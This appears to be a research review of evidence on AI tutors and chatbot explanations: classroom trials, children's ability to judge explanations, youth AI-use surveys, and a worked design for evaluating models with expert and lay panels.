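The most favourable evidence comes from tutoring systems whose designers decide in advance how the AI should teach. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of one such system, which Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, some saw a pre-written hint about their mistake and others chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, a model trained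 for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

The researchers then tested pupils in three ways. Pupils first tried the same question again. If they were still wrong, they had two attempts at a new question on the same topic. Finally, they moved on to the next unit, which built on the previous one.

| Correct answers | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI | Guessing |
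|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any attempt on the same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

Pupils with the supervised AI scored 27.6 points higher than pupils with a hint when they retried the question they had just discussed, but only 10 points higher on the next topic. The second test is easier to pass by guessing than it looks. A pupil who rules out the first mistake has a 1 in 3 chance of guessing the old question correctly, and then a 1 in 2 chance of guessing the new one in two attempts. The chance of getting at least one right is therefore 1 − (2/3 × 1/2), or two-thirds.

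Pupils scored 5.5 points higher on the next topic after the AI sessions than after sessions with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the advantage is likely but not certain. Supervisors changed about a quarter of the AI's messages, most often to avoid frustrating pupils with another question, so the trial compared a human tutor using AI with a human tutor working without it.

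Supervisors found only five factual errors in 3,617 draft messages, or about 1.4 per thousand. That count may be slightly low, because they looked for errors among the drafts they had changed, which leaves out any mistakes they had approved. The platform also made errors less likely by giving the model an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, which ordinary chatbot users don't do.

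As No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* points out, the supervisors removed the errors, so the results don't include any harm those errors might have done. The article estimates that a pupil who exchanged 50 messages with such a tutor in every mathematics lesson would see about 12 errors a year.

Only 27 pupils answered a survey at the end. They rated the tutoring 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the hints 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These ratings alone would have given an evaluator little reason to prefer tutoring.

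### Larger trials and later tests

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested an unsupervised AI tutor with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. All the pupils practised mathematics on the same software, but only some had the tutor, which guided them through their mistakes without giving direct answers. Some pupils also had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The pupils took a test about a week later.

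Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised, a difference that was only marginally significant. They did no better on the corresponding questions from a topic they hadn't practised. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* adds that the benefit was mainly on the easiest questions and did not extend to harder ones.

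Success during practice was a poor predictor of success on the later test. The three-in-a-row rule made pupils 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three consecutive answers right, but on its own produced no clear gain a week later. The AI tutor slowed pupils down, and they attempted fewer questions.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 schools in the same district. They randomly assigned whole grades to use the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial sessions. This raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year compared with the usual sessions. They think practice on the site without AI would have raised scores about as much.

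The pupils rarely used the tutor. For the typical pupil, only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake also included a message to Khanmigo, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore provides good evidence about what happens when schools provide an AI tutor, but little evidence about how good its explanations are.

Results can be much better when students actually work with the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard students learned physics from an AI tutor designed for their course. The students' scores on a test straight afterwards rose about twice as much as they did after a well-designed active-learning class.

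### Better scores with help, worse scores without it

Students' scores while using an AI can overstate how much they have learned. In another 2025 trial, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students solved more practice problems with unrestricted access to GPT-4, but did worse on a later exam without it than students who had never had access. According to a summary by Oreopoulos and colleagues, a version that withheld answers avoided this harm but did not improve exam scores. Even if GPT-4's explanations were accurate and convincing, students could have used them to avoid thinking.

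In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) gave master's students in two courses a multiple-choice test. One group in each course saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations during its first attempt. The table compares that group with the two groups that had no help at that stage.

| Course | GPT-4o's own score | Students without help | Students with GPT-4o's output |
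|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis | 90.0% | 79.3% and 80.9% | 85.0% |
| Computer vision | 84.4% | 91.4% and 94.8% | 86.1% |

In both courses, students who saw the output scored closer to GPT-4o's own score than the other students did. The output may have helped students who knew less than the model and misled those who knew more. But each group had only 9 to 16 students, and the researchers found no significant effect in their main statistical tests. They conclude that the explanations did not improve results in general, although students rated them as helpful.

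These scores measure how well students did while they could see the answers. Later, the group that had seen the output retook the same test without it and scored 83.5% in visual data analysis and 89.9% in computer vision. Students who had never seen it scored 80.7% and 91.8% on their second attempt. The groups were too small for either difference to be good evidence that the explanations taught or confused anyone.

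### From seeded errors to real ones

Real chatbots make fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that a language model wrote on answers to a mock statistics exam, and found at least one error in 7% of them. The figures imply an error rate of about 11% for feedback on wrong answers, where students most needed it, compared with under 3% for feedback on right answers.

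A rough calculation shows how much the error rate matters. Li and colleagues' participants scored about 35 points lower when they met errors. If every real error did the same damage, the average loss would be

error rate × 35 points

At an error rate of 7%, that is about 2.5 points, and at the British trial's 0.14% it is about 0.05. These are averages, and the few learners who met an error would lose much more. Each error might also do more damage when errors are rare, because people who rarely catch a chatbot in a mistake may stop checking it and so be more likely to be misled by the next one.

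Most of the tests also came within minutes of the lesson, and the trial with a one-week delay did not measure the effect of errors. A wrong idea from a chatbot might fade as quickly as the rest of the lesson, or it might last longer because it fits everyday experience, as the idea of stored force does. To find out, researchers would have to retest the same learners after weeks or months, and correct the mistakes only then. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer gave their misconception group the right explanation soon after the experiment, as research ethics required, so they could not track the misconception after that.

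## Studies of children and teenagers

Many children already ask AI questions. A ten-year-old who asks a chatbot why summer is warm usually knows less about the subject than the adults in most of these experiments knew about theirs, and may never have heard it explained, which makes the child easier to mislead. But children notice some faults in explanations from an early age.

### How many young people ask AI

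Between May and August 2026, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice. These figures are medians of the national results, not shares of everyone surveyed (Pplware, *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*). In 14 of the countries, the pollsters didn't select people at random, so the results may not match the wider population (Infobae, *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots*, 2026).

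The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion.

Estimates of how many American teenagers have used AI for schoolwork range from about half to more than four-fifths, depending on the question. In a Pew Research Center survey described in CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*, 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork. The figure was 70% in Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), for which pollsters asked 1,017 teenagers about "AI tools". Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) counted even rare use of any kind of AI, including the summaries above search results. Its figures imply that 81% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 86% of 16- and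 17-year-olds have had help from AI with schoolwork.

Much of this help isn't explanation. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 25% sometimes hand in an AI answer unchanged, and 43% ask AI to check an answer they have already written. Others want to understand something. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas quoted in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), uses ChatGPT and Gemini to make practice questions and to understand concepts outside the classroom.

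Most children would still rather ask a person than a chatbot for help with schoolwork. When Common Sense Media asked 9- to 17-year-olds whom they would turn to first, 58% chose a trusted adult and 23% a chatbot. Chatbots were the first choice of 14% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds. In the survey of teenagers, only 10% said they usually turn to an AI tool first when they get stuck. That question was about habits rather than preferences, and the possible answers also included "try to figure it out alone" and "search the internet".

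### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys tested whether the answers children received were right or whether the children believed them. Two-thirds of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork agreed that it helps them understand the work and not just finish it faster. They may be right, but students can misjudge their own learning, as did the Harvard students who wrongly felt they had learned more from lectures.

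Children's reports of what their schools have taught them are also hard to rely on. In one Common Sense Media survey, 51% said their school or a teacher had told them how to judge whether information from AI is accurate, but in the other, only 26% said a teacher had ever discussed this in class. The surveys covered different ages, and a school can send out a notice without any teacher discussing it, but the gap is wide enough to make either figure hard to use.

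Common Sense Media also asked whether AI can tell true things from false ones. Only 35% said no, the answer it counted as correct. That marking is debatable, because recent models were usually right about established climate facts in University College London's tests. A child who answered "probably true" may have thought that AI never makes mistakes, or only that it usually gets facts right.

### Which faults children notice

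A circular explanation repeats the question as if it were an answer, such as "It rains because water falls from the sky." In "Why Does Rain Fall?" (2014), Corriveau and Kurkul had 3- and 5-year-olds listen to two people, one who gave circular explanations and one who gave real ones. The 5-year-olds preferred the real explanations, but the 3-year-olds did so only when the explanations were short. Both age groups then preferred to learn new explanations from the person who had given real ones.

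Older children are also more likely to seek information after a weak explanation. In *"I want to know more!"*, Mills, Sands and colleagues (2019) gave 7- to 10-year-olds a tablet app with questions about animals and explanations that were either circular or described a mechanism. After rating an explanation, a child could ask for more information or move on to another animal. Children of all these ages were more likely to ask for more after circular explanations and after explanations they had rated poorly.

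Children also keep track of who has been right before. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, showed 3- and 4-year-olds two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. The two then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Children who could say which person had been wrong tended to believe the other person about the new object.

Children are less good at judging confidence. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, confidence, and calibration*, compared adults with children aged 5 and 6. Both groups gave more credit to people who were confident and to people who were accurate. Only the adults gave less credit to people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Adults who were doing a second task also had trouble with this, so it seems to take mental effort.

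All these skills are harder to apply to a chatbot. Chatbots rarely give circular answers, the fault that children spot earliest. A good record can mislead children, because a chatbot that is right about the dinosaurs a child knows well may still be wrong about something more obscure. A model that presents guesses and facts in the same tone is badly calibrated, a fault that the younger children in Tenney and colleagues' experiments overlooked.

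It is less clear whether young children trust a machine more than a person. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, had children aged 3 to 6 watch videos of a robot and a human naming objects. When both had been reliable, the children were more inclined to ask the robot and accept its answers. But a robot with a face and a body differs a lot from a chatbot, and the name of an object is much simpler than a scientific explanation. The result is a reason to run the same test with chatbots and science questions, but it can't substitute for that test.

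### French pupils and ChatGPT

The March 2026 revision of *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) reports on 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 from four French schools. Each pupil had an hour to work through six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5.

1. The pupil read the problem on paper, with a picture and a suggested question for ChatGPT. Some suggestions were precise, and others were vague or left out necessary details.
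2. The pupil reported how much they already knew about the topic and judged whether the suggestion was a good one.
3. The pupil asked ChatGPT as many questions as they liked, using the suggestion or their own words, and rated each reply from 1 (not useful) to 3 (the information they needed).
4. The pupil wrote an answer of up to three sentences in their own words.

The researchers then classified ChatGPT's replies as high-level or low-level. High-level replies were clear and helped the reader understand a mechanism or draw an inference. Low-level replies were vague, general, isolated or circular. This classification was based on depth, so the experiment didn't test whether pupils could spot a false explanation.

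The precise suggested questions produced high-level replies 84.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the vague ones and 38.9% for the pupils' own questions. Pupils could not reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones, and they used about three quarters of the suggestions they had judged to be poor.

They did no better at judging the replies. They gave a rating of 2 or 3 to 75.9% of the high-level replies and to 71.4% of the low-level ones, a difference of only 4.5 points. Abdelghani and colleagues also calculated a measure of sensitivity for each pupil:

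d′ = z(share of high-level replies accepted) − z(share of low-level replies accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who accepted 69% of the high-level replies and 31% of the low-level ones would have a d′ of about 1, and someone who couldn't tell them apart would have 0. The pupils' average was 0.07. Given how much their scores varied, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so they may have had a slight ability to tell the replies apart.

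The rating scale may understate how well the pupils judged the replies. A rating of 2 meant that a reply was "general/incomplete" and did not fully help the pupil understand the task, which is close to the researchers' own description of a low-level reply. Yet the researchers counted a 2 as acceptance, so a pupil who correctly noticed that a reply was too general was recorded as having missed the problem. Without separate figures for ratings of 2 and 3, it is impossible to tell how often this happened.

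### Follow-up questions and final answers

The pupils' behaviour is harder to explain away. They asked only 22 follow-up questions across 378 attempts at a problem, and 49 of the 63 pupils asked none. The paper also reports that pupils followed up 31.8% of the time after correctly rating a reply as unsatisfactory. This figure may be a mistake, because it matches the share of follow-up questions that came after a vague suggestion (7 of 22).

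Pupils had an hour for six problems, or ten minutes for each, including the ratings and the written answer. Some may have moved on because they were short of time. The exercise also offered them little reward for going further.

On average, pupils wrote a clear, deep and accurate answer to 51% of the problems. A pupil can't write a good explanation half the time by guessing, though a caption in the paper describes this result as chance level. The figure is still low, since ChatGPT could have helped with all six problems if the pupils had asked good questions.

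Pupils did better if they received more high-level replies, and if they asked follow-up questions after low-level ones. Pupils who said they knew more about the topic were worse at judging the replies, as were those with more positive attitudes to AI. The researchers didn't separately test what pupils knew, so the result for self-reported knowledge doesn't show that knowing more science makes anyone a worse judge. Both links are uncertain because each pupil rated only about six replies, which makes the individual scores rough.

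### Which results depend on the old model

ChatGPT 3.5 was already old when this version of the paper came out. The rates of high-level replies depend most directly on the model, because a better chatbot can often work out what a vague question means or ask the user to clarify it. Pupils can now also photograph a worksheet, whereas these pupils had to type their questions so that they couldn't copy the whole problem. Final scores might also be higher today, since they depend partly on the replies.

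The pupils' difficulty in judging replies depends less on the model's ability, although a more capable model would change the mix of replies. If nearly every reply were high-level, accepting them all would do pupils little harm. But they might find the few poor replies harder to notice, because the model would nearly always be helpful.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) later used the same set of problems with pupils who mostly had a newer model, GPT-4o mini. Those without special training averaged 10.29 out of 20, or about 51%, much like the earlier pupils. The two results are not fully comparable because the later experiment gave partial credit, and GPT-4o mini was a small model that is now old too. But the similar scores are a reason not to assume that a better chatbot will be enough.

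### A lesson that helped

Clerc and colleagues tested whether a short lesson could make pupils more demanding. They compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who didn't, all aged about 13 to 15 and from one French school. In the workshop, pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They also practised predicting whether a question would get a satisfactory reply, then trying the question and revising it. The practice covered subjects other than the science problems they worked on two days later.

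| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a precise suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a vague one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

(The difference for precise questions could easily be due to chance.)

The workshop clearly changed what pupils did but raised their scores by only about a point. Asking a follow-up question after using a vague suggestion was associated with answers about 5 points better out of 20, but only in the workshop group. Asking again probably helps only if the pupil knows what was missing the first time. Pupils who hadn't attended the workshop also did worse when they replaced a precise suggestion with their own question.

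Workshop pupils' verdicts on whether a reply was correct also depended more on whether the question was precise. Clerc and colleagues treat this as better judgment, having confirmed beforehand that precise questions generally produced good replies and vague ones poor replies. But they didn't collect the conversations because they wanted to protect the pupils' privacy, so they couldn't compare each verdict with the reply the pupil saw.

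The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so one group might have been better at science from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. All pupils had access to the chatbot during the test, so the scores measure how well they worked with it, not what they could explain without it.

### A lesson that didn't

Puppart and Aru (2025) reported a much less hopeful result in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned final-year high school pupils to two groups. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

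Pupils followed about 52% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce this, but it led pupils to ignore more of the right ones. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

Clerc and colleagues' workshop, unlike Puppart and Aru's lesson, included practice with a chatbot, which may work better than reading. Puppart and Aru assigned participants at random, so a difference between their groups is less likely to have distorted the result.

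The difference in what the pupils had to notice probably matters more. A pupil can see that a reply is too general, or that a question leaves out half the problem, by comparing it with the worksheet. But to reject a wrong solution to a puzzle, the pupil has to find the mistake, which takes some of the skill needed to solve the puzzle. A lesson about chatbots can teach pupils to look for gaps, but it can't teach them the mathematics they need to find a mistake. If this is right, the results don't conflict, and Clerc and colleagues' workshop might also have failed to help pupils reject wrong answers. They say it didn't cover checking facts against outside sources.

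### Learning the wrong idea first

Mistakes may do more lasting harm to children if the first idea they learn shapes how they understand later ones. For *Mental Models of the Earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) asked 60 American elementary school children about the shape of the Earth and where people live on it. Many had heard that the Earth is round but also thought of the ground as flat, so they combined the two. Some described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. Others thought there were two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one under their feet.

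Other researchers have argued that confusing questions produced some of these answers. Even so, the interviews illustrate how a child can accept a true statement without giving up a false belief. The trainee teachers who watched the correct physics video did much the same.

This is indirect evidence about chatbots. The children based their belief in a flat Earth on everyday experience, which constantly supports it. A chatbot's mistake about the number of moons around Jupiter has no such support and might fade within a week. The theory that seasons depend on the Earth's distance from the Sun is more worrying, because children know that it gets warmer near a fire. An evaluator looking for the errors most likely to last should start with topics where everyday experience suggests the wrong answer.

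### Having nothing to check against

Children also know less, which makes it harder for them to catch mistakes. The statistics learners who knew least beforehand were harmed most by errors deliberately added to a chatbot's output, and a child may know nothing about the topic. Abdelghani and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that younger pupils are also more likely to trust AI output.

Being able to spot an empty explanation does little to help children reject a false one that includes a mechanism. An older child might even think the distance answer meets a higher standard, because it describes how the warmth gets there.

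Asking an adult would help if the child thought to do it and the adult knew the answer. Most children say they would go to an adult first for schoolwork. Those who go to a chatbot first are more often older teenagers, who know more but also take harder subjects that fewer parents can help with.

### Stopping too soon

A child who feels satisfied may stop asking before reaching a real explanation. The most direct evidence is the 22 follow-up questions in the French classrooms. The pupils were old enough to recognize a poor explanation, since the 7- to 10-year-olds studied by Mills and colleagues asked for more after hearing one.

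Effort is one likely reason for the contrast. Children using the animal app could get more information without writing anything, while pupils using ChatGPT had to work out what was missing and type a new question. Abdelghani and colleagues point out that human tutors do some of this work by asking what a vague question means and checking whether the learner has understood. They also cite research in which children put less effort into their questions when the person answering seemed friendly and uncritical, as chatbots usually do.

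Pupils who attended Clerc and colleagues' workshop asked follow-up questions about twice as often as those who didn't, so this habit can change quickly, at least for two days. A developer could also change the chatbot, for example by having it ask the child to explain the idea back. Children who only want to finish their homework might find that annoying and give it fewer thumbs-up.

### What children would do otherwise

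Chatbots also have a large benefit to weigh against these risks, because they will answer at almost any hour and as often as a child asks. A shy pupil can ask for the same explanation five times. A teacher with 30 pupils can't offer that, and many parents have forgotten the science they learned at school. In the British tutoring trial, the supervised AI did about as well as human tutors and made very few factual errors.

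Teachers can also be wrong about the seasons, and textbook drawings of the Earth's orbit can mislead pupils. The fair comparison is between the chatbot's errors and those of whatever the child would otherwise have used.

Suppose a child has 100 questions about science. A parent answers 55 correctly and 15 wrongly, and doesn't know the other 30. A chatbot answers 92 correctly and 8 wrongly, so the child gets more right answers from it and about half as many wrong ones. These numbers are invented, and a good science teacher might do better than the chatbot. The comparison also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. A chatbot that guesses smoothly doesn't give the child a reason to check the answer, as a parent does by saying "I'm not sure, let's look it up."

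Children who find mathematics hard tend to have the most to gain from a patient explanation and to be the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Common Sense Media found that 55% of the AI users who find mathematics hard use AI for schoolwork at least once a week, compared with 46% of the others. For these children, I would put more weight on making the chatbot accurate than on teaching them to doubt it, since Puppart and Aru's pupils became more doubtful but followed just as many wrong answers.

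## How to design an evaluation with experts and lay people

An evaluation needs experts to establish which explanations are right, and lay people to show which ones readers believe and understand. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models for a chatbot that will explain medicines to patients going home. It could evaluate them as follows.

1. Decide who the explanations are for and what those people will do with them. Here the readers are adult patients without medical training, and they need to take a medicine safely.
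2. Collect questions that patients really asked, and draw a random sample.
3. Have both models answer every question. Pharmacists then mark each claim as true or false, without knowing which model wrote it.
4. Recruit patients and give each of them a mixture of right and wrong explanations.
5. Ask whether they accept each explanation. Then take it away and give them a transfer test, about a case it didn't mention.
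6. Report accuracy, acceptance of right explanations, acceptance of wrong ones and test scores as separate figures.

The hospital should write down its plan, including how it will choose between the models, before it collects any data. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) suggests registering such plans publicly when a study tests a definite hypothesis. Otherwise researchers can keep making small choices after collecting the data, such as whom to exclude, until almost any result looks significant.

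### Finding the questions and the readers

Records of real conversations are a good starting point for choosing test questions. For a test of how well models write Russian, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, grouped 181,000 prompts from a public collection of chats and derived 35 types of task from them. Specialists then wrote 2,100 new prompts, so that no model could have been trained on them. They wrote 50 prompts for most types, however common each type was in real use, so a model's average score over the whole test doesn't estimate how well it handles a typical request. The hospital should instead match the proportions in its records. For example, if a third of patients' questions are about side effects, a third of the test questions should be too.

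Real users also behave differently from users in tests. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,490 chats from tests of AI tutors and from real use. In the test data, students mostly followed the tutor's hints and guiding questions. Real students often ignored them and pursued their own goals, which may have been sensible if they only wanted to check an answer. An evaluator who pays people to act as cooperative learners may therefore be measuring conversations that are rare in real use.

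A random sample may contain too few mistakes to measure how often patients accept them. If a model is right 95% of the time, 100 explanations will include only about five wrong ones. The hospital can use the random sample to estimate accuracy, then add more of the model's mistakes for the patients to read. The enlarged set can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, included extra replies of a rare kind for its expert raters and gives the same warning. Mistakes the model really made are better than deliberately inserted ones, which may be easier or harder to spot.

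Finding suitable lay readers also takes effort. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested plain-language summaries of medical research on lay people recruited through an online site. The researchers excluded anyone with medical training or advanced biology courses, and only 128 of 397 recruits qualified and completed a survey about themselves. The 50 who finished the study all answered a question about health risks correctly, and the researchers think they understood health information better than the general public does. A hospital that tested a leaflet on people recruited online would probably miss the patients who struggle most with it, so it should recruit on its own wards.

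### Which questions belong to which panel

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Is each claim true? | Experts |
| Does the explanation omit something the reader needs to act safely? | Experts |
| How much harm could each mistake do? | Experts |
| Where did the reader get lost? | Lay people |
| Does the reader accept the explanation? | Lay people |
| Can the reader apply it to a new case? | Lay people take the test, and experts write the answer key |

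Van der Lee and colleagues generally prefer large panels of readers to small panels of experts. They cite a 1997 study by Lentz and De Jong in which experts found problems that readers missed but could only partly predict how readers would respond. That is a good reason to ask patients what they can follow rather than have pharmacists guess. But large panels of readers are better suited to judging qualities such as fluency than truth. On whether a dose is correct, a pharmacist's judgment should count for more than that of any number of patients. Martynov and colleagues had experts judge whatever required specialised knowledge and a crowd of ordinary raters judge some of the more subjective qualities.

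Chan and colleagues' study shows how the panels can work together. GPT-4o drafted ten comprehension questions for each piece of research, three medical annotators chose the best four, and lay readers answered them. The readers also rated the summaries for nine qualities, including simplicity and how well unfamiliar ideas were explained. Their ratings barely correlated with their comprehension scores (0.08 at most).

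An earlier study, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), found that 150 lay readers gave similar ratings to summaries by people and by a language model, but answered more questions correctly after reading the human ones. Readers who rated a summary more highly tended to understand it slightly better. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' result, because their study had only 50 readers and could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3. Even a correlation of that size would be too weak for ratings to replace a comprehension test.

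Van der Lee and colleagues report that when a form asks about several qualities at once, people's answers tend to rise and fall together, though less so when people see the text again for each quality. Patients should therefore accept or reject an explanation first, then rate its clarity separately.

### How to mark a simplification

Experts need a rating between "true" and "false" for simplifications that are imprecise but still lead readers to correct predictions. A pharmacist could give that rating to "antibiotics kill bacteria", but should rate "antibiotics kill germs" as false because it would lead a patient to expect antibiotics to cure a cold.

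Experts should check most carefully what a model adds to make a subject easier to understand, such as definitions and background. Chan and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 wrote summaries for a general reader, the original research supported about 98% of its simplified claims, but other medical papers supported only 64% of its added explanations. The 64% figure exaggerates the problem, because the automated check looked at only five extracts for each claim and a true statement might not appear in any of them. Similarly, *FactPICO* (2024) found that older models' simpler summaries of medical trials contained more false additions.

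Evaluators can also have an expert approve every explanation before lay people see it. *Translating Legalese* (2023) had a legal professional read all the AI-written summaries of court opinions before testing their effect on the public. This isolates clarity, since errors in the text are unlikely to be the cause of any confusion among readers. It can't show what readers do with a wrong explanation, which the hospital also needs to know.

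### When experts disagree

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by language models. Only about 30% of the papers described a way of resolving disagreements among the judges. Majority voting was more common than averaging or discussion.

The best method depends on the question. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three specialists each made 1,050 judgments about conversations, and the researchers used the median rating. They warn against treating expert ratings as the truth, because the specialists sometimes had reasonable grounds to differ. That advice is sound for empathy, but two pharmacists who disagree about whether a drug interacts with grapefruit can usually look up the answer.

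The pharmacists should therefore mark every claim independently, then compare their evidence, and call a claim "unsettled" if they still disagree. Patients can't be scored as right or wrong for accepting an unsettled claim, so explanations that depend on one should be left out of the acceptance test. The hospital should report the number of unsettled claims and calculate accuracy twice, first counting them as right and then as wrong. A model that scores 90% by one count and 78% by the other might be less accurate than a rival that scores 80%.

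Having two experts mark every item takes a lot of time. Chan and colleagues' annotators saved time by starting with ten shared items, on which their choices of questions overlapped by only 41%. They discussed the differences and then divided the remaining 109 items among themselves. Nobody would notice a mistake in the divided items, so for factual claims a second expert should re-mark at least a random sample of them.

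### A worked example with two models

Suppose each model has written 100 explanations. 90 of Model A's explanations are right, and patients accept 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. 80 of Model B's are right, and patients accept 90% of each kind. If each explanation has one typical reader, and accepting it means believing it, the results are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
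| Right explanations | 90 | 80 |
| Explanations that patients accept | 66 | 90 |
| True beliefs | 63 | 72 |
| False beliefs | 3 | 18 |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 0 points |
| False trust | 4.5% | 20% |

A hospital that asked only for patients' approval would choose B, by 90% to 66%. B does leave patients with nine more true beliefs, but also with 15 more false ones. Let a true belief be worth 1 and let a false one cost c. Model A is better if

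63 − 3c > 72 − 18c

c > 9 / 15 = 0.6

So A is better if the harm from a false belief is more than 0.6 times the benefit of a true one. For an app that explains pub quiz answers, the harm might be less than that, and B would be a reasonable choice. For medicines, the harm from a false belief can easily be five times the benefit of a true one, which would give A a score of 48 and B a score of −18.

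This calculation counts a rejected explanation as zero, which makes A look better than it is. Patients reject 27 of A's correct explanations but only 8 of B's, and someone who rejects sound advice may stop taking a medicine they need. If each such rejection does harm d, then A is better when c, the harm from a false belief, is greater than about 0.6 + 1.27d. If d is 0.5, c must be greater than about 1.23.

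The transfer test could change the result again. Suppose 80% of the patients who accept A's right explanations can apply them to a new case, compared with 60% for B. Patients would then have learned something usable from about 50 of A's explanations, compared with 43 of B's, so A would be ahead even with no penalty for false beliefs.

The estimate of A's false beliefs is the least certain of these figures because it comes from only ten wrong explanations. If patients accepted 60% of A's mistakes instead of 30%, A would leave them with six false beliefs, and the break-even cost would rise to 0.75. The hospital would still choose A for medicines. It should also ask patients why they rejected the 27 right explanations, since clearer wording might persuade some of them.

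### One score or several

Many organisations want a single number for each model, and a weighted average is the simplest way to get one. With equal weights for accuracy and approval, A scores 78 and B scores 85. A scores higher only if accuracy gets more than about 71% of the weight. But approval includes the 18 wrong explanations that B's readers accepted, which the average counts in B's favour, so a developer could make up for a model's errors by making them more convincing. The calculation with c avoids this because it subtracts false beliefs, but someone has to choose the value of c.

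The hospital could instead set a minimum accuracy and pick the clearest model that reaches it. Only A reaches a minimum of 85%, but both models reach 75%, and B then wins if the hospital uses approval to measure clarity. The choice of minimum therefore decides the result, and any accuracy above it is ignored. Chance also affects which models qualify, because a model whose true accuracy is 85% could easily score anywhere from 78% to 92% on a sample of 100. A limit on dangerous errors would protect patients better than a limit on all errors. The hospital should measure clarity with the transfer test, because otherwise the more persuasive model will win the second stage.

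The remaining option is to report several scores without combining them. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, argues that a rubric, an LLM judge and a delayed test of real learners are not interchangeable as evidence, and that a single number combines too many different qualities. But the hospital still has to pick a model, and a company with six scores can advertise the most flattering one.

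Publishing the separate figures along with the break-even weight of a false belief meets most of these objections. "A is better if a false belief does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a true belief does good" is short enough for a busy manager, and a hospital and a quiz app can draw opposite conclusions from it. That sentence leaves out rejected advice and failed transfer tests, so the other figures have to stay beside it.

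### How many judgments to collect

Suppose the hospital adds a warning to its chatbot and hopes that patients will accept 40% of wrong explanations instead of 50%. The number of independent judgments it needs in each group, with and without the warning, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, n is about 385. For a fall from 0.5 to 0.45, n is about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

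Judgments by the same person are not independent, since some people accept nearly everything. If each person judges m explanations, the evaluator has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are. With eight explanations each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, so each group needs about 655 judgments. That is still only 82 people, compared with 385 who judge one explanation each.

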